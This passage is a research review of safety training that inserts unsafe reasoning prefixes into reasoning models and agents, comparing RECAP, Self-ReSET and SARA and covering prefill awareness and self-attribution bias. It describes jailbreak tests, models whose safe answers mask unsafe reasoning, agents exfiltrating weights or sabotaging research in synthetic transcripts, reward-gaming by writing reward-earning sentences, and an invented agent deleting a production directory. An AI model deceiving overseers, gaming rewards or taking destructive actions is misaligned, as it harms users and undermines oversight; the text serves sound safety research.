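Self-ReSET, the method that Zhang and colleagues published in May 2026, rests on the opposite view. It has no prepared prefixes and gathers them while the policy trains:

1. The current policy answers ordinary prompts, with 16 runs for each.
2. A guard model labels every token of the reasoning. If it finds two unsafe tokens in a row, the program cuts the reasoning at the first unsafe token.
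3. The program stores the prompt together with this prefix. The store has room for 256 prefixes, and new ones push out the oldest.
4. The policy continues from the stored prefixes and earns a reward of 1 if it answers a harmful request safely or a harmless one helpfully, and 0 otherwise.
5. When the store is empty, training returns to ordinary prompts.

Runs that begin from a stored prefix never add new prefixes, so errors cannot build up from one round to the next.

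This procedure changes the share of forced starts during training. Each batch has 64 prompts, so a full store supplies four batches. Early on, when unsafe reasoning is common, up to four out of five batches consist of forced starts. As the policy becomes safer, fewer prefixes enter the store and more of the batches use ordinary prompts. RECAP keeps its share at one half throughout training.

The guard model limits which failures the policy can practise on, because a kind of unsafe reasoning that the guard doesn't recognize will never enter the store, however often the policy produces it. In a check on 2,935 pieces of reasoning, GPT-4o rated 94% of the pieces the guard flagged as unsafe, but the guard missed 904 unsafe ones, about a third of the total.

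Zhang and colleagues compared Self-ReSET with ordinary reinforcement learning and with RECAP, which they implemented themselves because its code was not yet public. The figures are percentages of safe answers to jailbreak prompts.

| Model | Test | Before training | No prefixes | RECAP, rerun | Self-ReSET |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 7B | WildJailbreak | 48.1 | 70.5 | 74.9 | 91.3 |
| | Fortress | 49.6 | 66.4 | 69.5 | 82.4 |
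| Llama 8B | WildJailbreak | 48.8 | 87.8 | 93.0 | 94.6 |
| | Fortress | 48.0 | 74.2 | 81.5 | 87.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | WildJailbreak | 56.0 | 82.8 | 80.2 | 95.1 |
| | Fortress | 48.9 | 62.7 | 62.5 | 77.2 |

Self-ReSET was best in every row, and its models still answered at least 96% of harmless requests. On plain harmful requests it had no consistent advantage. On one of the two sets, the 7B model scored 85.1%, compared with 86.1% without prefixes.

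The researchers checked whether the improvement came from recovery by counting how many runs with reasoning flagged by the guard still ended in a safe answer. This recovery rate was substantially higher for Self-ReSET than for the other reinforcement learning methods. Some of the remaining gain may come from avoiding unsafe reasoning in the first place. In one example, the trained model refused a request to write a defamatory article without starting to plan it.

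Each model then had to continue from unsafe reasoning it had produced on WildJailbreak, given either the first 50 tokens or all of it.

| Model | Inserted text | No prefixes | RECAP, rerun | Self-ReSET |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 7B | 50 tokens | 31.3 | 38.9 | 74.8 |
| | All the reasoning | 11.5 | 14.5 | 39.7 |
| Llama 8B | 50 tokens | 52.8 | 72.4 | 82.1 |
| | All the reasoning | 22.0 | 40.7 | 63.4 |
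| Qwen3-8B | 50 tokens | 56.6 | 60.4 | 87.7 |
| | All the reasoning | 40.6 | 40.6 | 81.1 |

The percentages are consistent with sets of only 106 to 131 prefixes per model, but most of the gaps between Self-ReSET and the other methods are far too large to be due to chance. Recovery usually became harder as the unsafe reasoning got longer. Self-ReSET trains on prefixes that stop at the first unsafe token, so it gives models little practice at recovering from a plan that is already complete. This cannot fully explain the drop, because RECAP's scores also fell even though it trained on much longer prefixes.

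In the hardest test, the inserted reasoning had no obvious warning sign, introduced a harmful purpose gradually, and made the request seem less serious than it was. The 7B Qwen model recovered in only 23.5% of cases after Self-ReSET and 2.0% after RECAP, and the 8B Llama model in 37% and 10.5%, respectively. A guard that looks for openly unsafe text may rarely collect examples of such reasoning.

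### Why the two teams disagree about the source

Peng and colleagues found that the source of the prefixes made little difference. Zhang and colleagues found a large advantage for a method that uses the policy's own recent failures. They also found that RECAP produced no gain for Qwen3-8B, whereas Peng and colleagues had measured a gain of 9 to 10 points on WildJailbreak for the smaller Qwen3-4B.

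The RECAP experiment compared unsafe reasoning from two sources, neither of which was the policy itself, so its result cannot show how either source would compare with the policy's own reasoning. The Self-ReSET experiment did include the policy's own failures, but it compared two complete methods that differ in many ways besides the source of the failures.

| | RECAP, original | RECAP, rerun by Zhang and colleagues | Self-ReSET |
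|---|---|---|---|
| Author of the unsafe prefixes | Fixed outside model | Qwen 7B before training | The current policy |
| Where they end | After 500 words | At length 500 | First unsafe token |
| When the policy trains on them | Half of the safety prompts | Half of the prompts | Before any ordinary prompt |
| Overcautious prefixes for harmless prompts | Yes | Yes | No |
| Safety reward | Graded | 0 or 1 | 0 or 1 |
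| Training prompts | 5,000, used once | 3,000, used six times | 3,000, used three times |

The comparison is better for one of the three models, 7B Qwen, because the rerun of RECAP took its unsafe prefixes from the untrained version of that model. RECAP therefore trained this policy on its own failures, although they were from before its training, and the policy still scored 16 points lower on WildJailbreak than it did with Self-ReSET. Since the prefixes did not come from a different model, the gap must come from their age, where they end, or some other difference in the table.

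RECAP gained more on the Llama model, which had prefixes from another source, than on the 7B Qwen model, which had its own. The gains over training without prefixes were 5 points and 4 points. Qwen3-8B was the only model with foreign prefixes that did worse, by under 3 points.

The change of reward probably hurt RECAP. When Peng and colleagues themselves tried a reward of 0 or 1 with the Llama model, the gain from prefixes on WildJailbreak shrank from 16 points to 9. A graded reward can differ between two unsafe answers, so a group in which every run fails still provides some signal. Self-ReSET does well without a graded reward, perhaps because its early cut leaves a mix of successes and failures in more groups.

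The two teams' scores are also not directly comparable, because Zhang and colleagues used a different grader and a sample of 250 WildJailbreak prompts. Before any training, the 8B Llama model gave safe answers to 24% of the prompts in Peng and colleagues' tests and 49% in Zhang and colleagues' tests. After training without prefixes, the figures were 73% and 88%, so Zhang and colleagues' version of RECAP had much less room to raise the Llama model's score.

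A further rerun of RECAP also produced mixed results. In *Towards Mitigating Deceptive Safety Alignment in Large Reasoning Models*, Zhou, Zare Zade and colleagues (2026) trained an 8B and a 14B model with and without prefixes. Each prefix was a fixed opening followed by 100 tokens from the 1.5B Qwen model. When unsafe reasoning was inserted at test time, training with prefixes raised the 14B model's share of safe answers from 92.7% to 99.0%, but the 8B model was already at 99.8% without them. Prefixes didn't improve either model's score on harmful prompts with nothing inserted, but those scores were all at least 96.6%, which left little room for improvement.

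These results provide more evidence about coverage and mixing than about the effect of which model wrote the prefixes. Two outside models can supply equally useful prefixes if they fail in similar ways, for instance by openly planning to comply with a harmful request. Similar failures are likely here because most of the models in these experiments learned from the same larger reasoner or belong to related families. These shared failures don't cover every case, and the hard-to-detect test shows that a policy can be nearly perfect after openly unsafe reasoning but still fail almost every time after subtle unsafe reasoning.

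Prefixes can also differ in length from the reasoning a model produces in use. After RECAP training, the 14B model's entire reasoning about a jailbreak prompt averaged 370 to 440 tokens. A 500-word prefix is longer than that, so RECAP mostly trains the model from points later in the reasoning than the trained model usually reaches. Self-ReSET starts each episode where the model's own reasoning first became unsafe, which is where a recovery would prevent the most harm.

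Fresh prefixes are plausibly better because a policy can soon stop learning from old ones. RECAP's policy learned to handle its inserted reasoning almost perfectly within a few hundred updates. Once all 16 runs from a prefix succeed, the policy learns nothing more from it, so using it six times wastes training. A store refilled from the current policy keeps supplying failures that the policy has not yet overcome.

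But neither team isolated the effect of refreshing the prefixes. That would require running Self-ReSET several times with the same cut point, reward and share of forced starts, and taking the prefixes from the current policy in one run, the untrained policy in another, and a different model in a third. The advantage of Self-ReSET is therefore good evidence for the whole method but weak evidence for any single part of it.

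### Safe answers after unsafe reasoning

RECAP and Self-ReSET reward only the final answer, so a model can earn the reward without rejecting the unsafe plan. One of RECAP's own tests suggests that this happens. When the researchers replaced all of the Llama model's reasoning with unsafe text and made it answer immediately, 98% of its answers were still safe. This is a useful defence, but it also means that the answer no longer depended much on the reasoning before it.

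Zhou and colleagues measured how often a model's reasoning and answer differ in safety. They count reasoning as safe if the model recognizes the harm and turns away from it in at least one sentence, or if a guard model classifies the reasoning as a whole as harmless. They call a mismatch "deceptive safety alignment", although their measure does not show intent to deceive. For one 8B model without further safety training, inserting unsafe reasoning raised the mismatch rate on plain harmful requests from 2.6% to 33.2%. Most of its answers remained safe, but it recognized the harm in its reasoning far less often.

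In their rerun of RECAP on this model, 99.4% of the answers after inserted reasoning were safe, but only 57.8% of the reasoning contained a sentence that recognized the harm and turned away. Their own method, SARA (Safety-Aware Reasoning Alignment), keeps RECAP's practice of putting prefixes on half of the prompts and changes the reward for harmful prompts to

$$R = \tfrac{1}{2}\,R^{\text{cot}}\left(1 - \frac{k^*}{N}\right) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,R^{\text{ans}}.$$

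Here $R^{\text{cot}}$ and $R^{\text{ans}}$ are a guard model's scores from 0 to 1 for the reasoning and the answer, and $N$ is the number of sentences in the reasoning. $k^*$ is the number of sentences before the first one where the model identifies the harm and turns away from it. If there is no such sentence, $k^*$ equals $N$ and the first term is zero.

Suppose a model writes 20 sentences of reasoning and then a perfectly safe answer. If it recognizes the harm after 5 sentences and the guard scores its reasoning 0.8, the reward is $0.5 \times 0.8 \times 0.75 + 0.5 = 0.8$. If it never recognizes the harm, the reward is 0.5. RECAP would give both runs the same reward, because their answers are equally safe.

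The new reward improved the reasoning at a small cost in the answers. On the test with inserted reasoning, the results for the 8B model were as follows:

| What the reward measures | Reasoning recognizes the harm | Safe answers | Reasoning and answer agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only (RECAP) | 57.8 | 99.4 | 70.9 |
| Safety of the reasoning only | 64.2 | 99.4 | 84.4 |
| Early recognition only | 71.6 | 93.3 | 81.5 |
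| All three (SARA) | 75.1 | 97.4 | 85.3 |

Rewarding only early recognition of harm made the answers less safe, so recognizing harm in the reasoning did not reliably lead to a refusal. With all three parts, a quarter of the runs still contained no sentence that turned away from the harm.

Practice on unsafe openings seems to have made the models somewhat less likely to reject a harmful request in their own reasoning, even though half of the training prompts had ordinary starts. In the same experiments, Zhou and colleagues also trained SARA without prefixes and tested both versions on harmful prompts with nothing inserted. The 8B model recognized the harm in 89.0% of runs when trained without prefixes and in 72.8% when trained with them. For the 14B model, the figures were 90.2% and 80.4%. RECAP showed smaller losses in the same direction. A trainer who checked only the answers would miss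 this decline, because they stayed safe in at least 95% of cases.

Unsafe reasoning before a safe final message would be more serious in a tool-using agent, because the agent can act on a plan before it writes that message. However, rewarding reasoning may teach a model to write the sentence that earns the reward while its behaviour depends on something else. Zhou and colleagues cite earlier work in which training pressure on reasoning made it less revealing. They checked their results with two graders that were not used in training, and SARA still led RECAP by 15 to 18 points in recognizing harm after inserted reasoning. The improvement is therefore not specific to one grader, but all the graders judge the same written text and would all accept a convincing sentence that had no effect on the answer.

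## Can a model tell that a prefix is not its own, and does that spoil the lesson?

Unsafe prefixes from another model, like those of Peng and colleagues, also differ in style from the agent's own writing. The agent could learn to distrust that style instead of the danger, as with the formal tone in the earlier example. It could learn this wrong lesson only if it can tell the other model's writing from its own.

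### Measuring prefill awareness

Prefill awareness is a model's ability to distinguish inserted or edited assistant text from its own earlier output. It is hard to measure with harmful text, because a model may object to the harm without noticing that it didn't write the text. In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) therefore used questions of taste, such as whether the model prefers indie games or blockbusters. They asked each question in seven wordings and kept only those that a model answered the same way every time, which left 652 of 1,527 questions for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5.

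They then inserted text arguing for the option the model did not prefer, either at the start of the model's reasoning, at the start of its answer, or as a complete earlier answer. They measured resistance (how often the model's final answer departed from the inserted position) and detection (how often the model said "not me" when asked afterwards whether it had written all of its earlier text).

Balanced accuracy is the average of how often the model correctly identifies inserted text and how often it correctly identifies its own. Guessing scores 50%. With inserted reasoning, Opus 4.5 scored 67.6%. It never mistook its own text for an insertion, so it must have detected about 35% of the insertions. It resisted 48.6% of them. Four of the eight models tested detected almost no insertions. But Opus had to answer immediately, and when it could reason first, its balanced accuracy rose to 96%.

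The results for inserted reasoning divide roughly as follows:

| | Returned to its own preference | Followed the inserted text |
|---|---|---|
| Said "not me" | 24% | 11% |
| Said "me" | 25% | 40% |

Opus resisted the inserted text in about 69% of the cases where it detected the insertion and 38% of those where it did not. Resisting may have helped Opus detect the insertion, because it was asked about authorship only after it had answered, and a change of mind is itself a clue. In one case, Opus explained that the reasoning favoured saltwater while the answer said freshwater, so someone must have tampered with the text. Across all models and types of insertion, the correlation between detection and resistance was only 0.08. When the inserted text was the start of an answer, Opus said it had not written the text but followed it anyway in 28% of cases.

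### Changing the style but not the argument

In these tests, each model had been instructed to write the inserted text itself. Wang and colleagues then had four other models rephrase the text without changing its argument, and estimated how much a foreign style and an opposing view each multiplied the odds of detection and resistance. The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't.

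| Model | Detection, foreign style | Detection, opposing view | Resistance, foreign style | Resistance, opposing view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7 | 1.7 | 1.6 | 32.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5.7 | 1.8 | 1.1 | 16.8 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 22.7 | 1.7 | 0.7 | 6.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.0 | 3.7 | 0.6 | 13.5 |

The style figures are for text that agreed with the model's preference. For text that opposed it, a foreign style multiplied Opus's odds of detection by about 4.2 but hardly changed its odds of resistance. So in the Anthropic models, style mainly affected detection, and the argument mainly affected resistance. Style had no effect on Gemini's detection.

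Opus detected inserted text less often when the writer of that text had five of Opus's natural answers whose style they could imitate. Its detection rate fell from 34% to 6% for reasoning and from 35% to zero for the start of an answer. Resistance also fell, but by less.

The researchers also tried 331 higher-stakes questions on topics such as seeking power and everyday morality. With inserted reasoning, Opus's resistance rose from 49% to 87%, while its balanced accuracy at detection fell from 67% to 53%, close to guessing. When it objected openly, it treated the inserted text as a leading question or its own mistake, and almost never said someone else had written it.

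This is encouraging for training. If models turn back mainly because of what a text proposes, a reward for turning back would strengthen a useful response, and the model wouldn't need to know who wrote the text. But nobody trained these models to turn back, and a reward can teach a model to use a cue it previously ignored, such as style, which the Anthropic models can clearly pick up on. The models in the main test also had a settled preference to return to, whereas an agent that reads a plan to delete `shop-prod` has to work out that the plan is dangerous.

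Nguyen, Ahmed and Kim (2026), in *Can LLMs Reliably Self-Report Adversarial Prefills, and How?*, did train models, but to recognise forced openings rather than resist them. They forced ten open-weight models to begin harmful answers and then asked, "Did you mean to say that, or was it an accident?" Where the forced opening had changed their behaviour, the models still claimed on average to have intended 25.3% of the answers. When they disowned an answer, they mostly cited safety. Removing the internal direction linked to refusal almost eliminated the difference between their replies about forced and natural answers. Much of the apparent recognition of foreign text therefore seems to have come from detecting harm.

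Nguyen and colleagues then trained nine of the models to answer the question correctly. The models' answers could become more accurate, but most of the models also became more likely to continue a harmful opening. Improving a model's recognition therefore does not necessarily make it better at resisting. The experiment did not test whether training a model to resist makes it rely on recognition.

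### Transcripts of misbehaving agents

Wang and colleagues also tested models on 500 synthetic transcripts in which an agent did something seriously wrong, such as copying a model's weights out of a company or sabotaging research. They cut each transcript off at a point in its last quarter, had the model continue it, and then asked whether the model had written the earlier messages. Opus 4.5 denied writing the earlier messages in 88% of the transcripts.

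This figure has no control for false alarms. The researchers would have needed transcripts in which Opus had behaved this badly, and these are hard to obtain. Opus may have said "not me" because of what the agent had done. A test on harmless versions of the same tasks supports this suspicion. With a similarly worded question, Opus's balanced accuracy was 50%, no better than guessing. A more detailed question raised it to 73%. With the original question, Opus scored 80% on transcripts of software repairs but only 52% on ordinary chats.

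Success also seemed to influence some models' authorship labels. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were more likely to label a software repair as their own if it had worked, even when another model had made it.

Another cue came from the testing software. When it reloaded messages written by GPT-5.2, it could add a tag that was sent to the model but didn't appear in the researchers' viewer. Opus sometimes cited these tags as its reason for saying it hadn't written a message, and removing them shifted its answers about chat transcripts by 24 percentage points. Trainers should therefore inspect the exact text that the model receives, because if every unsafe prefix contained such a tag, the model could easily learn to respond to the tag instead of the unsafe content.

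### A model can react without saying so

Models hardly ever mention inserted text unless someone asks. In another test, Wang and colleagues replaced one assistant message in each of 198 conversations with text from several sources. Asked how likely it was that someone had inserted the message, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.80 on a measure where guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. But when 14 models only had to continue the conversations, each mentioned tampering in fewer than 1% of cases. In one conversation about a Holocaust denier, the inserted message was about a programming tool. Claude Sonnet 4 rated the chance of tampering at 100% when asked, but otherwise continued as if the message were not there.

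A model may process text it didn't write differently even when it doesn't say that the text is foreign. In *From Simulation to Enaction*, G. and Lindsey (2026) measured entropy, which is high when a model spreads its probability over many possible next tokens and low when it is nearly certain. Five chat models read answers to the same 20 prompts, and each was most certain when reading its own. The effect was almost absent in models with about 2 billion parameters and strongest at about 70 billion. It seems to come partly from an internal measure of how surprising each token is, since a model finds few surprising tokens in text it wrote itself.

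When the researchers asked a 70-billion-parameter Llama model whether someone had supplied the opening of its answer, the model compared the opening with its stored record of the topic it would otherwise have written about. Swapping that record could reverse the verdict, even after the answer was finished. The internal measure of surprise played no part in this explicit detection.

Asking an agent whether it wrote a prefix is a poor test of whether training could exploit the difference between its own text and someone else's, because a reward can strengthen any internal signal that helps to earn it, including one the agent cannot report. G. and Lindsey warn that a model is in an unfamiliar state even when the reasoning it is given to continue is desirable. They did not test agents, whose transcripts constantly mix their own text with tool output.

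### Leniency towards one's own actions

A model may also find it easier to reject a plan it did not write. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) had ten models rate the risk or correctness of actions such as code changes and leaks of confidential email. The same action appeared either in a user's message, as something to review, or in the model's own earlier turn. Models often rated the action more favourably when it appeared in their own turn. In one setting, this made a model five times as likely to approve code that followed malicious instructions hidden in a file. Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the disclosure of a confidential document 9 or 10 out of 10 for risk in a fresh conversation and 0 when it had just disclosed the document itself. More reasoning did not consistently reduce this bias.

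The bias was strongest when the model had produced the action itself, and it often shrank or disappeared when another model had produced it. In a test on software repairs, models scored 0.99 on a scale from 0.5 to 1 at telling working code from failing code in a fresh conversation. The score fell to 0.89 when they rated code they had just written, but stayed at 0.99 when code from another model was in the same position.

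An injected prefix appears where the agent's own work would be, but another model wrote it, so the agent may judge it more strictly than a plan of its own. An agent that abandons 95% of injected plans could therefore abandon far fewer of the equally dangerous plans it makes itself. This is an inference, because Khullar and colleagues measured ratings that a user requested, not whether an agent stopped. They also found some bias towards foreign actions in simulated computer use.

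Just telling a model that it wrote something usually changed its rating of the text by less than half a point out of ten. But in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), all ten models rated text higher when a label named them as its author than when it named another model.

Even foreign mistakes are harder to correct in the assistant's turn than in a user's message. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, put identical errors in both places and defined the blind spot as

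$$1 - \frac{\text{accuracy with the error in the model's own turn}}{\text{accuracy with the error in the user's message}}.$$

Across 14 models that did not reason first, the blind spot averaged 64.5%. A model with a blind spot of that size that reached the right answer in 80% of cases when the error was in the user's message would do so in only about 28% when the error was in its own turn. Reasoning models had little or no blind spot. An injected prefix therefore keeps the difficulty that comes from being in the model's own turn, even if it loses any that comes from the model having written it.

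Training can reduce the effect of position. Tsui fine-tuned a Llama model with 8 billion parameters on 5,306 examples of reasoning from other models, many of which contained corrections. This cut its blind spot by 76%. Over 98% of the examples were not about mathematics, yet the model got better at correcting mathematical errors. The skill therefore carried over to a new subject, but the tests again used injected errors, so they don't show whether it also carries over to the model's own mistakes.

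### The brake light

Two older ideas explain why a difference in authorship could matter even if an agent seems to recover well in training. The first is causal confusion, in which a policy relies on something that accompanies the right action but is not the reason for it. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a car that learns from recordings that show the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. Because the light predicts braking, the car can learn to brake only when the light is already on. If the dashboard is covered, the car has less information but learns to look for pedestrians.

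De Haan and colleagues reproduced this in the video game Pong by printing the player's previous action on the screen. The policy predicted the expert's actions better on unseen recordings, but it played worse. They also cite a simulated driving experiment in which a policy given the car's past positions predicted recorded driving better than one without them. When driving, however, it covered only about half the distance and had nearly twice as many collisions. A later paper, *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020), calls the habit of repeating one's previous action the copycat problem.

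A language-model agent always has its previous actions in view, so it can easily become a copycat that repeats them. Training on injected prefixes rewards it for breaking that habit. But if every dangerous prefix shares a foreign style, that style becomes a cue like the brake light, and the agent may go on copying its own plans because they aren't written in that style.

As a remedy, de Haan and colleagues propose varying a possible cause and checking whether the right action changes. If someone switches the brake light on and off and an expert driver's decisions stay the same, the light is not a reason to brake. A trainer can do the same with style by presenting one dangerous plan in different voices.

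### The prize and the frog

The second idea is self-delusion, in which a model treats its own action as evidence about its situation. *Shaking the foundations* illustrates it with two boxes, one holding a prize and the other a frog. An expert who knows which box holds the prize always opens it. If a model learns from records of the expert but never knows where the prize is, it will pick a box at random. It will then be certain of finding the prize, because the chosen box always held it in the records.

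The correct calculation distinguishes between observing an expert's choice $a$ and making the choice oneself, which the notation $\text{do}(a)$ expresses:

$$P(\text{prize} \mid a) = 1, \qquad P(\text{prize} \mid \text{do}(a)) = \tfrac{1}{2}.$$

The same error can repeat over a longer task. In another example, a model imitates an expert who usually plays the best of five slot machines. The best machine pays out 75% of the time and each of the others 25%. In one run, the model treated its own choices as evidence of which machine was best, and it played the same wrong machine in 19 of 20 rounds, winning 5 times. When the model used only the results of its choices as evidence, it was playing mostly the best machine by the end of all three runs shown.

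*Shaking the foundations* recommends treating a token the model wrote and the same token from someone else as two different symbols, because they justify different conclusions. A model would then have to learn separately how to continue from each. If the agent can tell injected prefixes from its own text, training on them may therefore not teach it how to treat its own plans. It might learn that other writers' plans are no evidence of safety, but still assume that any plan of its own must have had a good reason. This would be backwards, because another writer may have checked the directory, whereas the agent's own plan adds nothing to what the agent has already seen.

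Having the expert correct the learner after the learner's own actions, as in DAgger, removes this self-delusion. Adding demonstrations or using a larger model does not remove it, because the recordings do not include what the expert knew. Self-delusion is therefore a reason to train on the learner's own actions even if the learner already imitates the expert perfectly on the expert's states.

### An experiment that separates style from content

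The existing experiments on recovery do not separate the two explanations. RECAP's cross-family test compared two foreign sources, and Self-ReSET used prefixes whose content and style both came from the policy. The missing experiment would train four copies of the same agent on dangerous plans. The plans would be devised by either the agent or another model and written in the style of either one, and each copy would get a different combination.

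Suppose the agent cleans up disks on practice servers. The trainer collects dangerous plans from the agent's runs and from another model's, then has each model rewrite both collections in its own style, which gives four collections. Every plan is rewritten because rewriting can itself leave traces. The four collections should also match in length, in how close each plan is to an irreversible act, and in how often the untrained agent recovers. One copy of the agent trains on each collection, with the same reward, masking and share of ordinary starts. A fifth copy trains without prefixes for comparison.

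Before training, the trainer should check that the styles differ for the agent. The trainer could ask the agent who wrote each prefix, measure the probability it assigns to each prefix's tokens, and use a classifier like professor forcing's discriminator to look for further differences.

The test that matters starts from ordinary tasks and counts how often each agent recovers from dangerous plans it has made itself. Three simple hypotheses and a combination of two of them predict different results:

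| What determines recovery from the agent's own plans | Own plans, own style | Own plans, foreign style | Foreign plans, own style | Foreign plans, foreign style |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent learns to recognize danger in general | High | High | High | High |
| The agent learns to distrust a foreign style | High | Low | High | Low |
| The agent learns only the kinds of plan it practised | High | High | Low | Low |
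| Both style and kind of plan must match | High | Low | Low | Low |

The test should include harmless plans written in a style other than the agent's own, because an agent that learned to reject that style should abandon them too. If an agent abandons harmless plans in every style, it has learned to stop too readily, and a high recovery rate would be misleading.

Hazards need to be fairly common in the practice tasks. If an agent makes a dangerous plan in 5% of its runs, 10,000 runs give about 500 hazards, enough to distinguish a recovery rate of 50% from one of 60%. The trainer must also count how many dangerous plans each agent makes, because an agent that avoids the easy hazards is left with the hard ones and could seem worse at recovery.

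Two more training runs would make the results easier to interpret. The first would use the agent's own dangerous plans word for word. If this worked better than the same plans rewritten in the agent's style, exact authorship would matter beyond style and content, as the leniency that Khullar and colleagues found might suggest. The second would add harmless plans in the foreign style to the foreign-style training, so that style no longer signaled when to stop. If recovery from the agent's own plans then rose to the level of the own-style groups, the problem would have been relying on style as a shortcut, and trainers could keep using prefixes from other models as long as they included harmless ones.

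## Does recovery learned from forced starts carry over to unforced runs and tool-using agents?

The clearest evidence that practice on supplied prefixes can carry over to tasks a model starts from scratch comes from mathematics. Setlur and colleagues chose 1,000 problems that an 8-billion-parameter Llama model had failed to solve in 512 attempts each. They kept sampling until they had one correct solution to each problem, then cut each solution at three random points between 40% and 80% of its length. Their method, PrefixRL, trained the model by reinforcement learning on the resulting 3,000 masked prefixes and the 1,000 original problems.

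The model became much better at the original problems with no prefix. The strongest alternative was supervised training on the correct solutions followed by ordinary reinforcement learning. For the same amount of computation, including the search for correct solutions, the model's final accuracy was more than 45 percentage points higher than this alternative's. A Qwen model with 4 billion parameters gained 30 points. On the 2025 AIME, a mathematics competition for school students, the Llama model's first-attempt score rose from 38.2% to 61.3%.

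A quarter of the training problems had no prefix, so these figures don't isolate the effect of the prefixes. The models trained only on prefixed problems are better evidence, because they still improved on problems without a prefix. Their accuracy rose first at the prefix lengths used in training, then at shorter ones, and finally with no prefix, a pattern Setlur and colleagues call back-generalization. It took longer to appear when the training prefixes were very long, but it was measurable after 800 training steps.

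Back-generalization depends on parameters that many states share, and the researchers saw signs of this sharing when they tracked keywords for particular solution strategies. A strategy's frequency rose or fell at the same time in runs that started from a prefix and runs that started from the problem alone, even for a problem where over 90% of the prefixes did not contain the keyword.

Practice transfers best when the prefix and the task that follows it are related. In one experiment, the prefix contained one problem and a full attempt at solving it, and the model then had to solve a second problem. After training on pairs that needed the same strategy, the model solved the second problem within four attempts 63% of the time. It also solved the first 60% of the time, although it had never been trained to solve it. Ordinary reinforcement learning on the second problem alone reached 18%. When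 the problems were unrelated, the prefix made no difference.

Setlur and colleagues suggest that a model may backtrack from the prefix into states like those at the start of the problem, and so practise the early decisions too. If this is right, the kind of recovery matters for safety training. A disk-cleaning agent practises a decision it faces in every ordinary run if it rejects the plan to delete `shop-prod` and asks again which directories are safe to remove, but not if it only writes "I should stop here".

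The source of the prefixes mattered little in mathematics. Qwen's solutions worked for training Llama, and Llama's worked for training Qwen.

### Why the guarantee needs correct prefixes

Setlur and colleagues' proof that prefixed problems do not conflict with the original ones is short. Let $V_0(\pi)$ be the expected number of original problems that a policy $\pi$ solves, out of $N$, and $V_p(\pi)$ the expected number of prefixed problems, out of $M$. PrefixRL maximizes the sum of the two, and no policy can do better than

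$$V_0(\pi) + V_p(\pi) = N + M.$$

The proof assumes that every prefix comes from a correct solution and that the model could represent a policy $\mu$ that writes exactly these solutions. This policy solves all $N$ original problems. It also completes all $M$ prefixes correctly, because each prefix is the beginning of what it would have written anyway. It therefore reaches $N + M$, so any policy that maximizes the sum must also reach $N + M$, which requires solving all $N$ original problems.

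A second result, on how fast a model learns, depends on the same assumption. Suppose a solution takes 20 steps, with two choices at each and only one correct sequence. A model that guesses every step succeeds about once in a million attempts. With the first 19 steps supplied, it succeeds half the time and soon learns the last step. With 18 supplied, it only has to learn step 19, and so on back to the beginning. Setlur and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, ordinary reinforcement learning needs exponentially more attempts as solutions get longer, whereas learning backwards avoids this growth.

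Hazardous prefixes do not meet the assumption, because they come from runs that went wrong. The two parts of the sum can then pull in different directions. Suppose a trainer uses 100 ordinary tasks and 300 hazardous prefixes, and a simple model can learn only one of two habits:

| Habit | Ordinary tasks completed | Recoveries from prefixes | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carry out the current plan | 95 of 100 | 0 of 300 | 95 |
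| Abandon the current plan | 60 of 100 | 270 of 300 | 330 |

Training would select the second habit, although it is much worse in ordinary use. If the prefixes were correct, the first habit would do better both in training and in ordinary use. A more capable model could learn to judge each plan and do well in both settings, but the theorem no longer guarantees that training will favour a policy that is best on ordinary tasks.

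A reward that gives full marks to any run that ends well can formally restore the assumption. A run in which the agent plans to delete `shop-prod`, reconsiders and clears `old-builds` instead would count as a correct solution, and the trainer could cut a prefix from it. But in that case the theorem guarantees only the best result under that reward, and an agent that always writes the dangerous plan and then takes it back would get full marks.

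Back-generalization might still occur with hazardous prefixes, since it was found experimentally and the theorem does not explain it. The results with inserted reasoning are mixed. RECAP made chat models safer on jailbreak prompts when no reasoning was inserted, but models that Zhou and colleagues trained with unsafe prefixes recognized harm less often in their own reasoning.

### Matching the transcript to the world

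When actions are inserted into the transcript, the practice server's files, accounts and running programs have to match it. If the transcript shows that the agent revoked an access key, that key must stop working. If the transcript shows that the agent deleted files but the next directory listing still includes them, the agent has a sign that the start was forced, and it could learn to recover only when it sees such contradictions.

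The safest way to get a match is to run the injected commands on a practice server and record what they return. The trainer then copies the server's state so all 16 runs in a group start from the same point. Copying works for files but not for an email that has reached a customer or a payment to another company, so the trainer has to simulate outside services.

A language model can also simulate tools by making up their results. ToolEmu does this for 144 agent tasks, including one in which a user asks the agent to delete files from an almost full disk. Simulation takes little work and puts no real files at risk. But the simulated server has only the properties that the model's output includes, so a recovery that depends on how deletion really works may succeed or fail for the wrong reason.

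### Before, during and after the deletion

The right behaviour depends on how far the damage has gone when the prefix ends. The table continues the invented disk-cleaning example, in which the engineer wants at least 100 GB free, `shop-prod` takes up 310 GB and `old-builds` takes up 140 GB.

| Where the prefix ends | State of the practice server | Good behaviour | What the reward should check |
|---|---|---|---|
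| Before: the agent has planned the deletion | Both directories are intact | Reject the plan, find out what uses each directory, and ask before removing `old-builds` | The shop stays online, and the agent frees the space or asks a sensible question |
| During: the deletion is running in the background | Part of `shop-prod` is gone | Stop that process and no other, check that it has stopped, and alert the engineer | How much data survives, and whether the report is accurate |
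| After: the deletion has finished | `shop-prod` is gone and the shop is offline | Stop cleaning, avoid writing to the disk, look for a backup, and tell the engineer what happened | Whether the remaining chances of recovery survive, and whether the report names the command and the loss |

The middle case exists only if the agent gets control back while its command is still running. The agent can't intervene if the tool returns nothing until the command finishes. In practice, slow commands often run in the background or exceed a time limit.

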